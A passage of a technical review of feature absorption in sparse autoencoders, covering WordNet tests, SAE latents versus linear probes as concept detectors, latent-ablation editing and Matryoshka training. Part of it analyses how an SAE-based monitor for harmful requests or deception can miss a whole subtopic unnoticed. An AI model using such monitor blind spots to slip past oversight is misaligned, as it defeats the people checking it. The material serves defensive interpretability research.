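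With one active child, using the parent's latent alone gives a loss of $\alpha^2 + \lambda$ and using the child's gives $\lambda$, so the parent's is never the better choice. This kind of absorption, in which the parent's latent replaces the children's, therefore can't occur in the spelling test, because a word has only one first letter and is only one word. The usual kind is nearly the opposite, since the children's latents replace the parent's. A single active child is enough for it to occur, and full absorption becomes harder when several children appear together.

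The threshold also leaves out a third option. A latent for "apple and banana together" would reconstruct that combination exactly with a loss of $\lambda$, which is lower than the loss from either strategy. A wide dictionary has room for many such combinations, as Till pointed out in 2024. The formula therefore shows which of the two strategies is better but doesn't identify the best dictionary.

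The numerical check described earlier used 20,000 samples in each of its 30 synthetic settings, and the formula's largest error was 5.3%.

For the harder test, Zhang and colleagues used real concept families from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns into a taxonomy. They chose families whose children are single tokens and examined public TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M. For each family they measured a gap, defined as how well the SAE's decoder directions match the family's shared direction, minus the average match for its children. They predicted a negative correlation between threshold and gap, with lower thresholds going with larger gaps.

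| Families | Layer 6 | Layer 11 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 families used to choose the measure | −0.681 | −0.933 |
| New families (75 at layer 6, 41 at layer 11) | −0.605 | −0.914 |

These are rank correlations that control for family size. As a further control, the researchers replaced each family's children with children from other families. None of 500 shuffles matched either result on the new families, which gives $p = 0.002$, the smallest value possible with that many shuffles. The correlations therefore depend on real families, though the shuffled families could also differ from the real ones in word frequency or in how similar their words are.

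They are weaker support for the formula itself. The test replaces $k$, the number of children present at once, with the family's total number of children. Holding that number constant makes the factor $k/(k-1)$ constant too, so the threshold is proportional to $\alpha^2$. The result shows that families with more similar members look more parent-like in the decoder, which is plausible without any theory of thresholds.

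Zhang and colleagues developed the gap measure after their preregistered test failed. In that test, they counted how often a family's members shared the same strongest latent. They had predicted a correlation of −0.6 or lower and got +0.41. They traced most of the failure to family size, since members of a small family are more likely to share a latent by chance. They fixed the gap measure's definition before scoring the new families, so the second row of the table is a fair test of it, but only the failed test looked at which latents fire.

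The other experiments add little evidence. Summing the activations of one to four children raised the activation along the parent's direction almost linearly, as it must when each child contains a copy of $v$. Adding a family's parent direction to the model's activations raised its preference for the parent category by a median of 0.0523 logits, or about 5% in odds. Adding the child direction had exactly the same median effect, so this experiment doesn't distinguish the parent from its children.

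### Which results carry over from letters

The definitions have to be separated before the results can be compared.

| Source | What happens to the parent's latent | Active children needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chanin and colleagues | It is silent on a child, and another latent supplies its direction | One |
| SAEBench | It contributes too little, and other latents supply some of the rest | One |
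| Grandien and colleagues (soft form) | It fires more weakly as a child's latent fires more strongly | One, of varying strength |
| HiPACE | It replaces the children's latents | At least two |

HiPACE argues that Matryoshka training can lower the threshold for absorption, as the paper defines it, from $\alpha^2 k/(k-1)$ to $\alpha^2$, which would make that kind of absorption more likely. Bussmann and colleagues report that the same training reduces absorption under the usual definition. The two claims don't conflict because they use different definitions, as Zhang and colleagues themselves note.

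The basic effect does carry over. The family test uses essentially the same definition as the letter test and found the effect in every SAE, as Bussmann and colleagues had for words about women. But it seems to take a different form. These are the scores at an L0 of 120, again as percentages:

| SAE | Letters, fractional | Letters, full | Families, fractional | Families, full |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
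| TopK | 21.7 | 22.8 | 52.7 | 25.0 |
| BatchTopK | 25.3 | 21.4 | 55.2 | 29.6 |
| Matryoshka | 37.5 | 35.0 | 46.4 | 25.2 |

The fractional score is about twice the full score for families, but the two are nearly equal for letters. In families, either the general latent often still fires weakly, or several latents together replace it and no single one reaches 40%. Both are plausible for hierarchies of meaning, where strengths vary and a child concept doesn't always imply its parent. A test that counts only cases where the general latent doesn't fire would therefore miss more absorption in families than in letters.

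The trends with sparsity and width are harder to generalise. On Gemma-2-2B, absorption fell with higher L0 and rose with greater width. On GPT-2, it mostly rose with L0, and Dalili and Mahdavi found no consistent effect of width between 12,288 and 49,152 columns. The GPT-2 results differed from the Gemma-2-2B trends for letters as well as families, so the difference is more likely to come from the model or the training set-up than from the kind of hierarchy.

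Of the results on spelling, the rankings of SAE types carry over least well to other hierarchies. SAEBench found Matryoshka SAEs among the best on letters. On GPT-2, they were the worst on letters but often the best of the ordinary types on families. Someone choosing an SAE to track countries or weekdays would learn more from a small labelled test on those words than from any published letter score.

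## Using a latent as a concept detector

People who use a latent as a detector take any activation above zero to mean that the concept is present, and zero to mean that it is absent. Absorption makes the zeros unreliable, because the latent also outputs zero on absorbed cases, where the concept is present.

### Precision and recall at different sparsities

Chanin and colleagues measured how well first-letter latents work as detectors in the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, at widths of about 16,000 and 65,000. They averaged precision, recall and F1 over the main latents for the 26 letters. The scores varied widely, but no SAE matched the probe.

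Letter latents in dictionaries with a low L0 tended to have high precision and low recall, while those in dictionaries with a high L0 caught most of the right words but also fired on many wrong ones. Mean F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12, and about 50 to 100 in layers 13 to 25. Chanin and colleagues caution against treating these ranges as optimal, because the best L0 differed between letters. In the first ten layers, rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0, while other letters did best at around 30 to 50.

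Base rates may explain the difference. Suppose a latent fires on 95% of the words that have some property and on 0.5% of the words that don't. If 10% of all words have the property, the latent's precision is about 95%. If only 0.1% have it, precision drops to 16%, because false alarms far outnumber correct detections. Raising L0 makes a latent fire more readily, so it lowers precision much more for rare concepts than for common ones. The concepts that people want to monitor, such as deception, are usually rare.

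Sparse dictionaries absorb more, but Chanin and colleagues say this only partly explains their low recall. On the SynthSAEBench data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same trade-off between precision and recall. They know exactly when each synthetic feature is present, so bad labels can't be the cause. Linear probes on that data reached a precision of 0.980 and a recall of 0.968. Two factors that don't require a hierarchy also lowered the SAEs' F1 scores. Stronger correlations between features lowered them slightly. A wider spread in feature strengths lowered them for every SAE, because weak occurrences are hard to tell from interference.

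### A detector with 95% recall and one blind spot

To illustrate absorption, *SAEBench* describes a "starts with S" latent that fires on 95% of S-words and fails on an arbitrary 5%. The value of a detector with 95% recall depends on which cases it misses. For example, a hypothetical latent for harmful requests with the same recall would miss 50 of 1,000 such requests.

| Subtopic | Harmful requests | Detected | Recall |
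| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud | 400 | 400 | 100% |
| Malware | 300 | 300 | 100% |
| Weapons | 250 | 250 | 100% |
| Poisons | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

Overall recall is an average of the subtopics' recalls $r_g$, weighted by each subtopic's share $w_g$ of the harmful requests:

$$R = \sum_g w_g\,r_g.$$

Missing a subtopic completely therefore lowers the score by only that subtopic's share, which is five percentage points here. AUC, which many of the studies below use, falls even less. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. If the latent never fires on harmless requests, its AUC is $0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.975$.

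Ten requests about poisons would all get past the detector in the table. A detector that missed a random 5% of requests would have the same recall, but if its errors were independent, the chance of all ten getting past it would be about one in ten trillion. The recall of the detector in the table also depends on the mix of requests, and would fall to 70% if poisons made up 30% of them.

Small test sets can miss the problem. If someone tests the latent on 20 harmful requests drawn at random, there is a 36% chance that none of them concerns poisons, and the measured recall is then 100%. With 100 requests, about five misses will usually appear, but they look like ordinary noise until someone sorts them by subtopic. If someone thinks to test that subtopic, three labeled requests about poisons are enough to expose the gap, since a detector with 95% recall on poisons would miss all three only once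 in 8,000 tries.

The failure is also hard to detect from reconstruction error, because in the two-feature model the SAE reconstructs absorbed inputs perfectly. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) works through a small case in which a concept's main latent catches seven of ten examples and other latents cover the remaining three. It scores this as 30% absorption with full compensation. The other latents preserve the reconstruction, but a monitor that reads only the main latent still misses those three examples. A person who looked at every active latent might notice one for poisons, but would still have to recognise it as a sign of a harmful request.

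Partial absorption does less damage, provided that the detector's cut-off is zero.

### From spelling to deception

Chanin and colleagues warn that absorption matters most where a latent has to track a behaviour fully, such as bias or deception. Tian and colleagues similarly point out that if a latent for harmful requests fires on only some of them, studying it reveals only how the model handles those. These examples are illustrative, since Chanin and colleagues measured absorption on spelling tasks and neither study measured it in a latent for deception or harmful requests.

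Applying the spelling results to such a latent requires two assumptions. The first is that the dictionary has latents for specific kinds of deception, such as falsely claiming to have run a test, which is plausible, at least in wide dictionaries. The second, which is less certain, is that the specific concept nearly always implies the general one, as "short" implies "starts with S". For example, a question about poisons may come from a worried parent, so a "poisons" latent would often fire on harmless text. By the earlier calculation for leaky hierarchies, this should weaken absorption, and a detector with a cut-off of zero might still work.

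Scarce labels are a firmer reason for concern. Anyone can check what letter a word starts with, but labeling deception requires judging what a model was trying to do, and there are few confirmed examples. A deception latent could therefore miss examples without anyone noticing, whereas a complete word list would reveal similar misses in a first-letter latent within minutes.

Tian and colleagues found broader evidence of misses with a test that uses newly written texts instead of a list of concepts. They define a latent's sensitivity as the share of these texts that activate it. In Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000 latents but 0.85 to 0.87 with about a million. Sensitivity was higher in SAEs with a higher L0. Wider dictionaries also had lower sensitivity in all seven architectures from the SAEBench collection.

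Absorption varies with width and L0 in the same directions, at least for letters on Gemma-2-2B, so it could explain part of this result. But Tian and colleagues, who describe absorption as a special case of poor sensitivity, didn't test how much of it was present. Sensitivity also fell with width in Matryoshka SAEs, where absorption rises only slightly with width. The test provides little evidence about rare concepts, since it covered only latents that fired often enough to provide 15 examples and still fired on shortened versions of them. These requirements excluded about half of the latents in the 65,000-latent dictionaries and 79% in the largest.

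### Recovering the missing cases

One possible fix is to count the concept as present whenever the main latent or any absorbing latent fires. In a strict hierarchy this adds no false positives, because the child concept always implies the parent. For example, if a detector for words starting with S also accepts the "short" latent, it is still correct every time that latent fires on "short".

Real absorbing latents can also activate on many tokens outside the concept. Zhang and colleagues examined an "st" latent for which only 56% of the activating tokens start with S. If they counted its activations on the same test tokens as its absorbed words, adding this latent to the detector would recover 306 S-words but also produce roughly 240 or more false alarms.

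Finding all the absorbing latents is also hard. Comparing decoder directions with that of the main latent yields candidates without labels, but someone must still check which candidates imply the concept. Chanin and colleagues' automated search uses labelled words at every stage. With enough labels for such a search, a researcher can instead train a linear probe on the model's activations. In the two-feature model, a probe along the parent's direction gives the same score for "sun" and "short", because both activations contain that direction in full. The main latent's failures to activate come from the SAE's encoder, which the probe doesn't use.

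A $k$-sparse probe uses labels to automate the search. It handles ordinary splits well but is less suited to absorption, because absorbing latents often fire on few examples. *SAEBench* selects latents by comparing their average activations on positive and negative examples. Suppose the main latent fires at strength 1 on 90% of the positive examples, and a latent for one word fires at strength 5 on 0.1% of them. If neither fires on negative examples, the differences in average activation are 0.9 and 0.005, so the word's latent ranks far down the list.

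Scoring also doesn't encourage extending the list. In the hypothetical detector for harmful requests, adding a latent that caught every poison request would raise F1 by 0.026, from 0.974 to 1, which is just short of the usual 0.03 threshold for another main latent.

Lowering the latent's firing threshold is simpler, but it helps only if absorption is partial. In the two-feature model, the main latent's encoder gives these values before any threshold applies:

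| Input | No absorption | $\delta = 0.33$ | Full absorption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parent alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parent and child | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At $\delta = 0.33$, any threshold below 0.67 catches every case. Under full absorption, the latent has the same value on an input with both features as on an input with neither, so no threshold can separate them. In a real model, interference adds noise to these values, and a lower threshold also causes more false positives.

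Another option is to ignore the encoder and project the activation onto the main latent's decoder direction, which absorption leaves intact. In the two-feature model, this recovers every missed case. None of the studies discussed here tests it on a language model, where it would have drawbacks. The encoder also helps filter out interference, and the decoder direction only approximates the concept. For the "starts with S" latent that misses "short", the decoder direction's cosine with the probe was only about 0.6. Choosing a sensible cut-off would also take at least a few labels, though fewer than training a probe from scratch.

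### SAE probes against linear probes

An ordinary probe is the obvious choice when there are plenty of labels. SAE latents might still have an advantage when labels are few or unreliable, because a probe limited to a handful of meaningful latents is less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, ranging from whether a name belongs to a basketball player to whether one sentence logically follows from another.

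Kantamneni and colleagues used Gemma-2-9B for the main experiments and repeated the central ones on Llama-3.1-8B. The SAE probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained on the model's activations. For each task, they chose the best method on validation data and recorded its AUC on a separate test set, to avoid picking the winner with hindsight. They did this once with only the baselines and again with the SAE probes added.

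With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, an SAE probe was selected by validation on 14 of the 113 tasks. The average test score fell slightly when SAE probes were available. The researchers then made the tasks harder by cutting the training set to as few as two examples, making one class as rare as 5%, and flipping up to half of the labels. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve the average score in any of these settings.

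An earlier Anthropic study found a slight advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues investigated why. The Anthropic study took each latent's maximum over all the tokens in a text, whereas they had used only the last token. When they also took the maximum, the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baselines still used only the last token, and adding a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to reduced that share to 8.7%.

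SAE probes did have one notable success, on the CoLA dataset, which labels sentences as grammatical or not. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with about a quarter of the dataset's labels. On those disputed examples, a single latent that fires on ungrammatical text agreed with the vote much more often than a linear probe trained on the original labels. The SAE was trained without the labels, so its latents can't learn labelling errors. But the same advantage didn't appear on average when the researchers flipped labels at random.

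A 2025 report from Google DeepMind, by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, is closer to the monitoring case. They trained probes on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. The training data combined harmful and harmless requests, some of them altered. An alteration might surround a harmful request with a jailbreak (wording meant to get around a model's refusals), or make it harmless by adding an instruction to count its words. The final test used different datasets and different alterations to see whether the probes would generalise.

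A linear probe scored an AUC of 1.0 on held-out data of the same kind and above 0.999 on the new kind. The best single latent couldn't fit even the training set. Combining five or more latents closed most of the gap, and about 20 were enough to fit the training data, but probes on these combinations still did clearly worse than the linear probe on new kinds of prompts. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite. They also cite work by Apollo Research in which linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception.

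*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) summarises another comparison, by Wu and colleagues, of methods for detecting 500 concepts on Gemma-2-2B. Four other methods, including logistic regression and asking a language model, detected the concepts better than the SAE did.

### How much of the gap is absorption?

None of these comparisons measured absorption, but some of their results limit how much it could explain.

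Kantamneni and colleagues found that dictionary width made little difference to the performance of SAE probes. If absorption were the main problem, the probes should have done clearly worse on wider dictionaries. Raising L0 improved the probes, as expected if absorption was hurting them, but a higher L0 also preserves more information of every kind. Among the eight SAE architectures they compared, including Matryoshka SAEs, newer designs did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

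Smith and colleagues' results suggest that SAE reconstructions lose information. They compared linear probes trained on the reconstructions with probes trained on the original activations. On new kinds of prompts, the reconstruction probes' AUC was 0.048 lower with the original Gemma Scope SAE and 0.039 lower with one they had trained further on chat data. Absorption alone shouldn't cause such a loss, because the absorbing latent still writes the parent's direction into the reconstruction, so something else must be missing or distorted. Further training on chat data also closed about half the gap between the SAE probes and the linear probe, so the SAE's training data evidently mattered.

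Smith and colleagues list several possible explanations. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, or the SAE may have learned those concepts badly. Some directions may be missing from the dictionary. The dictionary may also represent misleading cues just as well as the real ones. Absorption would be one way for the SAE to learn concepts badly, and Smith and colleagues mention it among the ways latents can be warped.

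A latent's failure to fire on a concept can look like absorption even when there is no evidence of absorption. Kantamneni and colleagues trained SAE probes to recognise English sentences containing the phrase "living room", then tested them on French translations. The most relevant latent scored an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French, and it didn't fire on the French phrase. A French latent may have absorbed the concept, or the original latent may track only the English words. To find out, one would have to check whether another latent supplies the "living room" direction on French text, and they didn't report such a test.

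The researchers tested whether irrelevant latents caused the poor generalisation. A language model ranked the top eight latents by relevance, and the researchers kept only the most relevant one in the probe. This raised AUC on the new data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, while a third task appeared to need all eight. These gains were much smaller than the drop between familiar and new data.

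Another problem, raised in the LessWrong discussion *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, is that the comparisons use the same layer for every task. A model may represent a concept in a few clean latents at one layer but not at the chosen one. That would hurt a probe restricted to a few latents more than one that can use the whole activation.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, raised a more basic objection in comments on the DeepMind report. Even if an SAE divided activations perfectly into understandable parts, Marks wouldn't necessarily expect sparse probes on its latents to generalise better than ordinary probes. On this view, the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, not whether SAEs find the right concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly concede that even a model's true features might give probes only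 a mild advantage.

This is a good reason not to read the probing results as a measure of SAE quality, but it doesn't make SAE latents better detectors. Even on SynthSAEBench, where every concept is a real feature with its own direction, linear probes clearly beat the best SAE's latents. Someone who wants to catch harmful requests needs the method that catches the most, regardless of why it does better.

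### Discovery instead of detection

Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results mostly come from testing SAEs on the wrong kind of task. Detection starts with a concept that is already specified, and there are good alternatives to SAEs for that. SAEs are more useful for finding concepts nobody thought to specify, because they provide a long list of candidates without labels.

Their main example is a study of why some news headlines attract more readers. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, picked out the latents that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe each one. Compared with methods that skipped the SAE, this method produced more hypotheses that held up statistically, and human raters found them more helpful.

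An unreliable latent does less harm when researchers use it only to find a concept, such as "protests". They can then label the headlines for that concept directly, and the new labels will include protest headlines on which the latent never fired. If they use the latent as a detector instead, they don't relabel the headlines, so every miss becomes an error in the result.

However, the second step can only correct concepts that reach it. If absorption stops a general latent from firing on the cases that matter most, the latent will predict the outcome less well, and researchers may never select it. Absorption can also mislead people who use latents to explain a particular output, because the model may be using a concept even when the latent for it is inactive.

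Neel Nanda, who coauthored both the DeepMind report and the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, also found discovery the most convincing use. Replying to Marks, Nanda said that several problems had lowered expectations for SAEs, including absorption, missing features, low sensitivity and repeated failures on practical tasks. Marks attributed only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to finding unanticipated problems, and more to controlling what a model uses when no data isolate the unwanted part. For example, a classifier meant to predict people's professions may also rely on their gender. Researchers could identify the gender latents by reading their descriptions and switch them off, without collecting data that separate gender from profession.

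### Editing a concept by switching off its latent

Setting latents to zero in this way removes a concept only if all the latents that represent it have been found, as *SAEBench* also notes about its ablation tests. Changing a few important latents can still alter the model's behaviour, so an edit that works on some inputs doesn't show that all of the concept's latents have been found.

Chanin and colleagues tried such an edit on first letters. They encoded Gemma-2-2B's activation for a word with an SAE and set the main latent for the word's first letter to zero. They then chose a new letter at random and set its main latent to that latent's average strength on words that start with the new letter. If the model relied on these latents, it should now name the new letter.

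They ran this on layers 0 to 9 with SAEs of both widths. The best SAEs, in layers 7 to 9, replaced the letter to a substantial degree on average, but some words switched to the new letter completely while others were unaffected. Success also depended on the original letter and the new one.

Absorption predicts exactly this kind of unevenness. In the two-feature model, a word with both features has the activation $f_1 + f_2$, of which the main latent contributes only $(1-\delta)f_1$. Setting that latent to zero leaves

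$$\delta f_1 + f_2.$$

Without absorption ($\delta = 0$), the edit removes the parent completely. With full absorption, it changes nothing, because the main latent was already at zero. On the word "short", for example, the "starts with S" direction comes from the latent for that word, so the edit leaves it in place. If the edit also adds the "starts with D" direction, the activation contains both directions, and the model's answer will depend on which is stronger.

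The best settings for editing also fit this account. Editing worked better with the narrower SAEs, which absorb less, and at an L0 of about 75 to 150. Chanin and colleagues connect this to the latents' higher F1 scores, but in these layers F1 was highest at a lower L0, around 25 to 50. Recall seems a better explanation. The experimenter already knows the word starts with S, so false alarms on other words don't matter, but the S latent has to be active on this word for the edit to remove anything.

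Switching off the absorbing latent as well would remove the remaining S direction, but it would also remove the information that the word is "short". A cleaner edit would subtract the concept's direction from the whole activation, regardless of which latents contributed it. That requires a good estimate of the direction, which usually comes from a linear probe trained on labeled data.

Chanin and colleagues don't report whether the words that resisted editing were the absorbed ones. Some may have resisted for other reasons, for example because the letter was also encoded in the SAE's reconstruction error or in a direction that the main latent doesn't write to. Sorting the words by absorption score before editing would show how many of the failures absorption explains.

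## Training nested dictionaries to reduce absorption

The fixes described so far work around absorption in an SAE that already has it. Another approach changes the training loss so that absorption no longer lowers it. The best-known method of this kind is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann and colleagues describe it in their 2025 paper and in an earlier forum post, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, from December 2024. The first part of the dictionary has to reconstruct activations by itself, so a general latent there can't rely on a more specific latent later in the dictionary.

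### How nested training works

A Matryoshka SAE has the same encoder and decoder as an ordinary SAE, but the order of its latents matters. The researcher chooses a series of increasing lengths $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, where $m_n$ is the full width. The first $m_i$ latents form a prefix, and each prefix contains all the shorter ones. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all the prefixes:

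$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Bigl\|a - \Bigl(b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j \le m_i} f_j d_j\Bigr)\Bigr\|_2^2,$$

plus a small term that keeps latents from going permanently silent.

In the main experiment, the dictionary had 65,536 latents and five prefixes, with lengths of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. One training step works as follows:

1. The encoder computes the activations of all 65,536 latents.
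2. BatchTopK keeps an average of $k$ of them per token.
3. The decoder adds the contributions of the first 2,048 latents to its constant offset. This is the first reconstruction.
4. It adds the next 4,096 latents to get the second reconstruction, and continues until it has used the whole dictionary.
5. The five squared errors, all with equal weight, make up the loss.

BatchTopK selects active latents from the whole dictionary at once, so the prefixes don't have separate limits on how many can be active. Most of the active latents come from the early part of the dictionary. In a similar SAE with 36,864 latents, the first 2,304 supplied about 22 of the 32 latents active on an average token. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch selection, and people use the full dictionary like any other.

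Training can also sample new prefix lengths at random at each step, favoring short prefixes and always including the full dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues compared random and fixed lengths on Gemma-2-2B and found similar results, with fixed lengths slightly ahead on sparse probing and spurious correlation removal (SCR). They used fixed lengths for their main experiment.

### Why a hole now costs something

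In the two-feature model from the proof, suppose the general latent belongs to a small prefix and the child's latent comes later. On an input with both features, the general latent writes $(1-\delta)f_1$ and the child's latent supplies the rest, so the full dictionary's error is zero as before. The small prefix has no child latent, so its squared error is

$$\|f_1 + f_2 - (1-\delta)f_1\|^2 = 1 + \delta^2.$$

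The 1 comes from the child's own direction, which nothing in the small prefix represents. The $\delta^2$ is the price of the hole.

| $\delta$ | Error of the small prefix | Error of the full dictionary | L1 cost in the full dictionary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

An ordinary SAE's loss includes only the last two columns, so full absorption gives the lowest loss for any positive penalty. Including the small prefix makes partial absorption optimal, and we can calculate how much (the papers don't do this calculation). If each prefix has its own L1 penalty, lowering the general latent's activation by $\delta$ on inputs with both features reduces the penalty by $2\lambda\delta$ and adds $\delta^2$ to the reconstruction error. The total loss is lowest at $\delta = \lambda$, up to a maximum of 1. A penalty of 0.05 therefore lowers the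 general latent's activation by only 5%, while the ordinary loss would reduce it to zero. The child's frequency cancels out, so in this simple model the amount of absorption is the same for rare and common children.

With BatchTopK, absorption still frees a slot for another latent, but in a nested dictionary it also raises the reconstruction error of every prefix that contains the general latent but not the child's latent. If the general latent is in the first of five groups and the child's latent is in the last, absorption raises the error in four of the five loss terms.

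### A synthetic tree and "Lily"

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the method on 20 synthetic features arranged in a tree, where a feature can occur only if its parent does. They trained an ordinary SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, each with 20 latents. Both used an L1 penalty, and the Matryoshka SAE also used ten random prefixes per batch. When a child was present, the parents' latents stopped firing in the ordinary SAE but kept firing in the Matryoshka SAE. Each decoder direction in the Matryoshka SAE also closely matched one true feature, though small overlaps remained.

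Their example from a real model is the "female words" latent described earlier, which missed "Lily" in an ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents. A Matryoshka SAE for the same model, with 25,000 latents and the same average sparsity, had latents for "Lily" and "Sue" as well as a general latent that didn't miss either name. By the earlier argument about width, absorption should have been worse in a dictionary 25 times as wide. This is a single chosen example, though, so it can't show how often nesting works.

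### Results on Gemma-2-2B

For the larger test, they trained Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B at five sparsity levels and compared them with the SAEs from *SAEBench*, using the same data in the same order. At an L0 of 40 and a width of 65,536, the results were:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absorption | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Main latents per letter, on average | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

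The difference in absorption is far larger than plausible noise between training runs. Hidden splitting can't explain it either, because the nested SAE split its letter features less.

An ordinary SAE can reach similar absorption if many more of its latents are active. In the results from Ghosh and colleagues discussed earlier, a BatchTopK SAE of the same width had an absorption score of 0.077 at an L0 of about 160. The comparison is rough because the training data differed, but it suggests that an ordinary SAE needs about four times as many active latents to match a nested one with an L0 of 40.

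On 35 classification tasks, a probe on the single best latent did better with Matryoshka SAEs than with BatchTopK SAEs at every sparsity level. Matryoshka SAEs beat all the other designs only at the lower L0 values. Written descriptions of Matryoshka latents predicted the latents' activity about as well as descriptions of BatchTopK latents did.

Decoder directions also overlapped less in the Matryoshka dictionary than in the BatchTopK one. Bussmann and colleagues trained a second SAE on each dictionary's decoder directions, as in the "Einstein" example. It explained 55% of the variance for BatchTopK and 42% for Matryoshka. Absorption adds the parent's direction to many children's directions, so less absorption should lower this percentage. But 42% is still a lot, and some of it presumably reflects real similarities between concepts.

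*SAEBench* found that absorption rises much less with width in Matryoshka SAEs than in other designs. The calculation above would predict this, since extra latents at the end of the list do not change the small prefixes' errors. SCR scores generally improved with width for Matryoshka SAEs and fell for most others. A single wide Matryoshka SAE could therefore serve for both general and specific concepts, whereas without nesting, someone who wants both has to train SAEs of several widths and check each.

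The advantage is less clear on small models. Matryoshka SAEs led on SCR with Gemma-2-2B but not with Pythia-160M, and they did worst in the GPT-2 letter test described earlier. In models trained only on chess and Othello games, where the true features of the board are known, Bussmann and colleagues found no significant difference between designs at low L0 and somewhat worse results for Matryoshka at high L0. The two SynthSAEBench comparisons also disagreed. It's not clear whether model size, prefix lengths or other settings explain these differences.

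### Worse reconstruction and slower training

At the same L0, a Matryoshka SAE reconstructs activations slightly less well. Some loss is inevitable because absorption reduces the number of active latents, and Matryoshka training gives up most of that saving. Below an L0 of 100, *SAEBench* ranked Matryoshka fifth of seven designs on how well the model still predicts text from the reconstruction, ahead of only P-annealing and ReLU. The gap mostly closed between 100 and 500. But above 200, Matryoshka SAEs often lost their lead on the other tests, so they are mainly useful at the sparsity levels people normally choose.

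Five prefixes also lengthened training by about half. When Bussmann and colleagues used three instead, the model's predictions worsened less, but absorption was higher. With ten, absorption fell slightly, but predictions and the scores for written descriptions got worse. Five was a compromise, and the exact number doesn't seem critical.

### Protection stops at the prefix boundary

If the parent's latent and the child's latent are in the same group, every prefix contains either both or neither. The parent's latent can then stay inactive when the child is present without adding reconstruction error in any prefix, so the incentive to absorb is as strong as in a standard sparse autoencoder.

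This could happen fairly often, because the first group in the main experiment had 2,048 latents, enough for many general concepts and many common words. Early latents also tend to fire most often, so a common child is more likely than a rare one to share a group with its parent. Some of the remaining 0.05 absorption may come from such pairs, though nobody has checked. The slight improvement with ten prefixes fits this explanation, because more boundaries separate more pairs.

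Random prefix lengths can in principle separate any two latents, but a boundary rarely falls between close neighbors.

The method also relies on the parent's latent coming first. Suppose the parent is present on 25% of inputs with strength 1, and the child on 5% with strength 3. The child then contributes more to the mean squared length of the activations ($0.05 \times 9 = 0.45$ against $0.25$), so a prefix with only one latent reduces reconstruction error more by representing the child. Because the parent is present whenever the child is, that latent's decoder direction will include some of the parent's direction, so the loss on the small prefix encourages the mixing that nesting was meant to prevent.

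### Narrow prefixes mix children into the parent

The argument for nesting depends on a small dictionary learning the general concept cleanly when it has no room for the specific ones. But in the one-latent experiment on feature hedging described earlier, the latent learned the parent feature with some of the child feature mixed in.

The latent mixes the two directions because training minimizes squared error. A latent that writes only $f_1$ misses the child completely whenever it is present. Writing a little of $f_2$ as well adds a small error on the many inputs with the parent alone, but reduces the larger error on inputs with both. Squaring penalizes one large error more than several small ones, so the mixture gives a lower loss.

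The best mixture is easy to calculate if we ignore the bias terms. The ratio of child to parent in the latent's direction is

$$r = \tan\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\arctan\frac{2p_{11}}{p_{10}}\right).$$

With the usual frequencies ($p_{10} = 0.20$ and $p_{11} = 0.05$), $r$ is 0.24, close to the ratio of about a quarter that Chanin and colleagues found in their trained SAE. The average error is 0.038, compared with 0.050 for a clean parent latent. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't solve the problem, because the child occurs only with the parent, so the mixture doesn't make the latent fire more often.

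Matryoshka SAEs can mix a parent feature with its children even when the dictionary has enough latents to separate them. One example has a parent and two children, with a full dictionary of three latents and a small prefix of one. Each feature could have its own latent, but the prefix has to reconstruct the input with only one, which pushes that latent toward a mixture of all three features. If each child independently accompanies the parent 40% of the time, the best single latent for reconstruction contains each child at almost half the parent's strength.

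This also distorts the children's latents. When the first child is present without the second, the parent's latent still adds some of the second child's direction. The first child's latent learns a negative component along that direction to cancel it. Adding more prefixes doesn't help as long as one of them contains the parent's latent without the children's. This may explain the small overlaps left in the synthetic tree.

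The harm from hedging depends on how the latent is used. In the one-child example, the mixed latent's input is 0.97 with the parent alone and 1.20 with both features. A detector built on this latent would still catch the parent in both cases, so hedging is less harmful than absorption for monitoring a strict hierarchy. But if the child can occur alone, the input is 0.23 when it does, and the detector may raise a false alarm. Hedging also makes editing less precise, whether or not the child can occur alone, because switching off the latent removes part of the child too.

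The first-letter absorption score doesn't measure any of this. A main latent that supplies all of the letter's direction gets a perfect score even if it also writes parts of several words, so the drop from 0.49 to 0.05 shows only that absorption fell.

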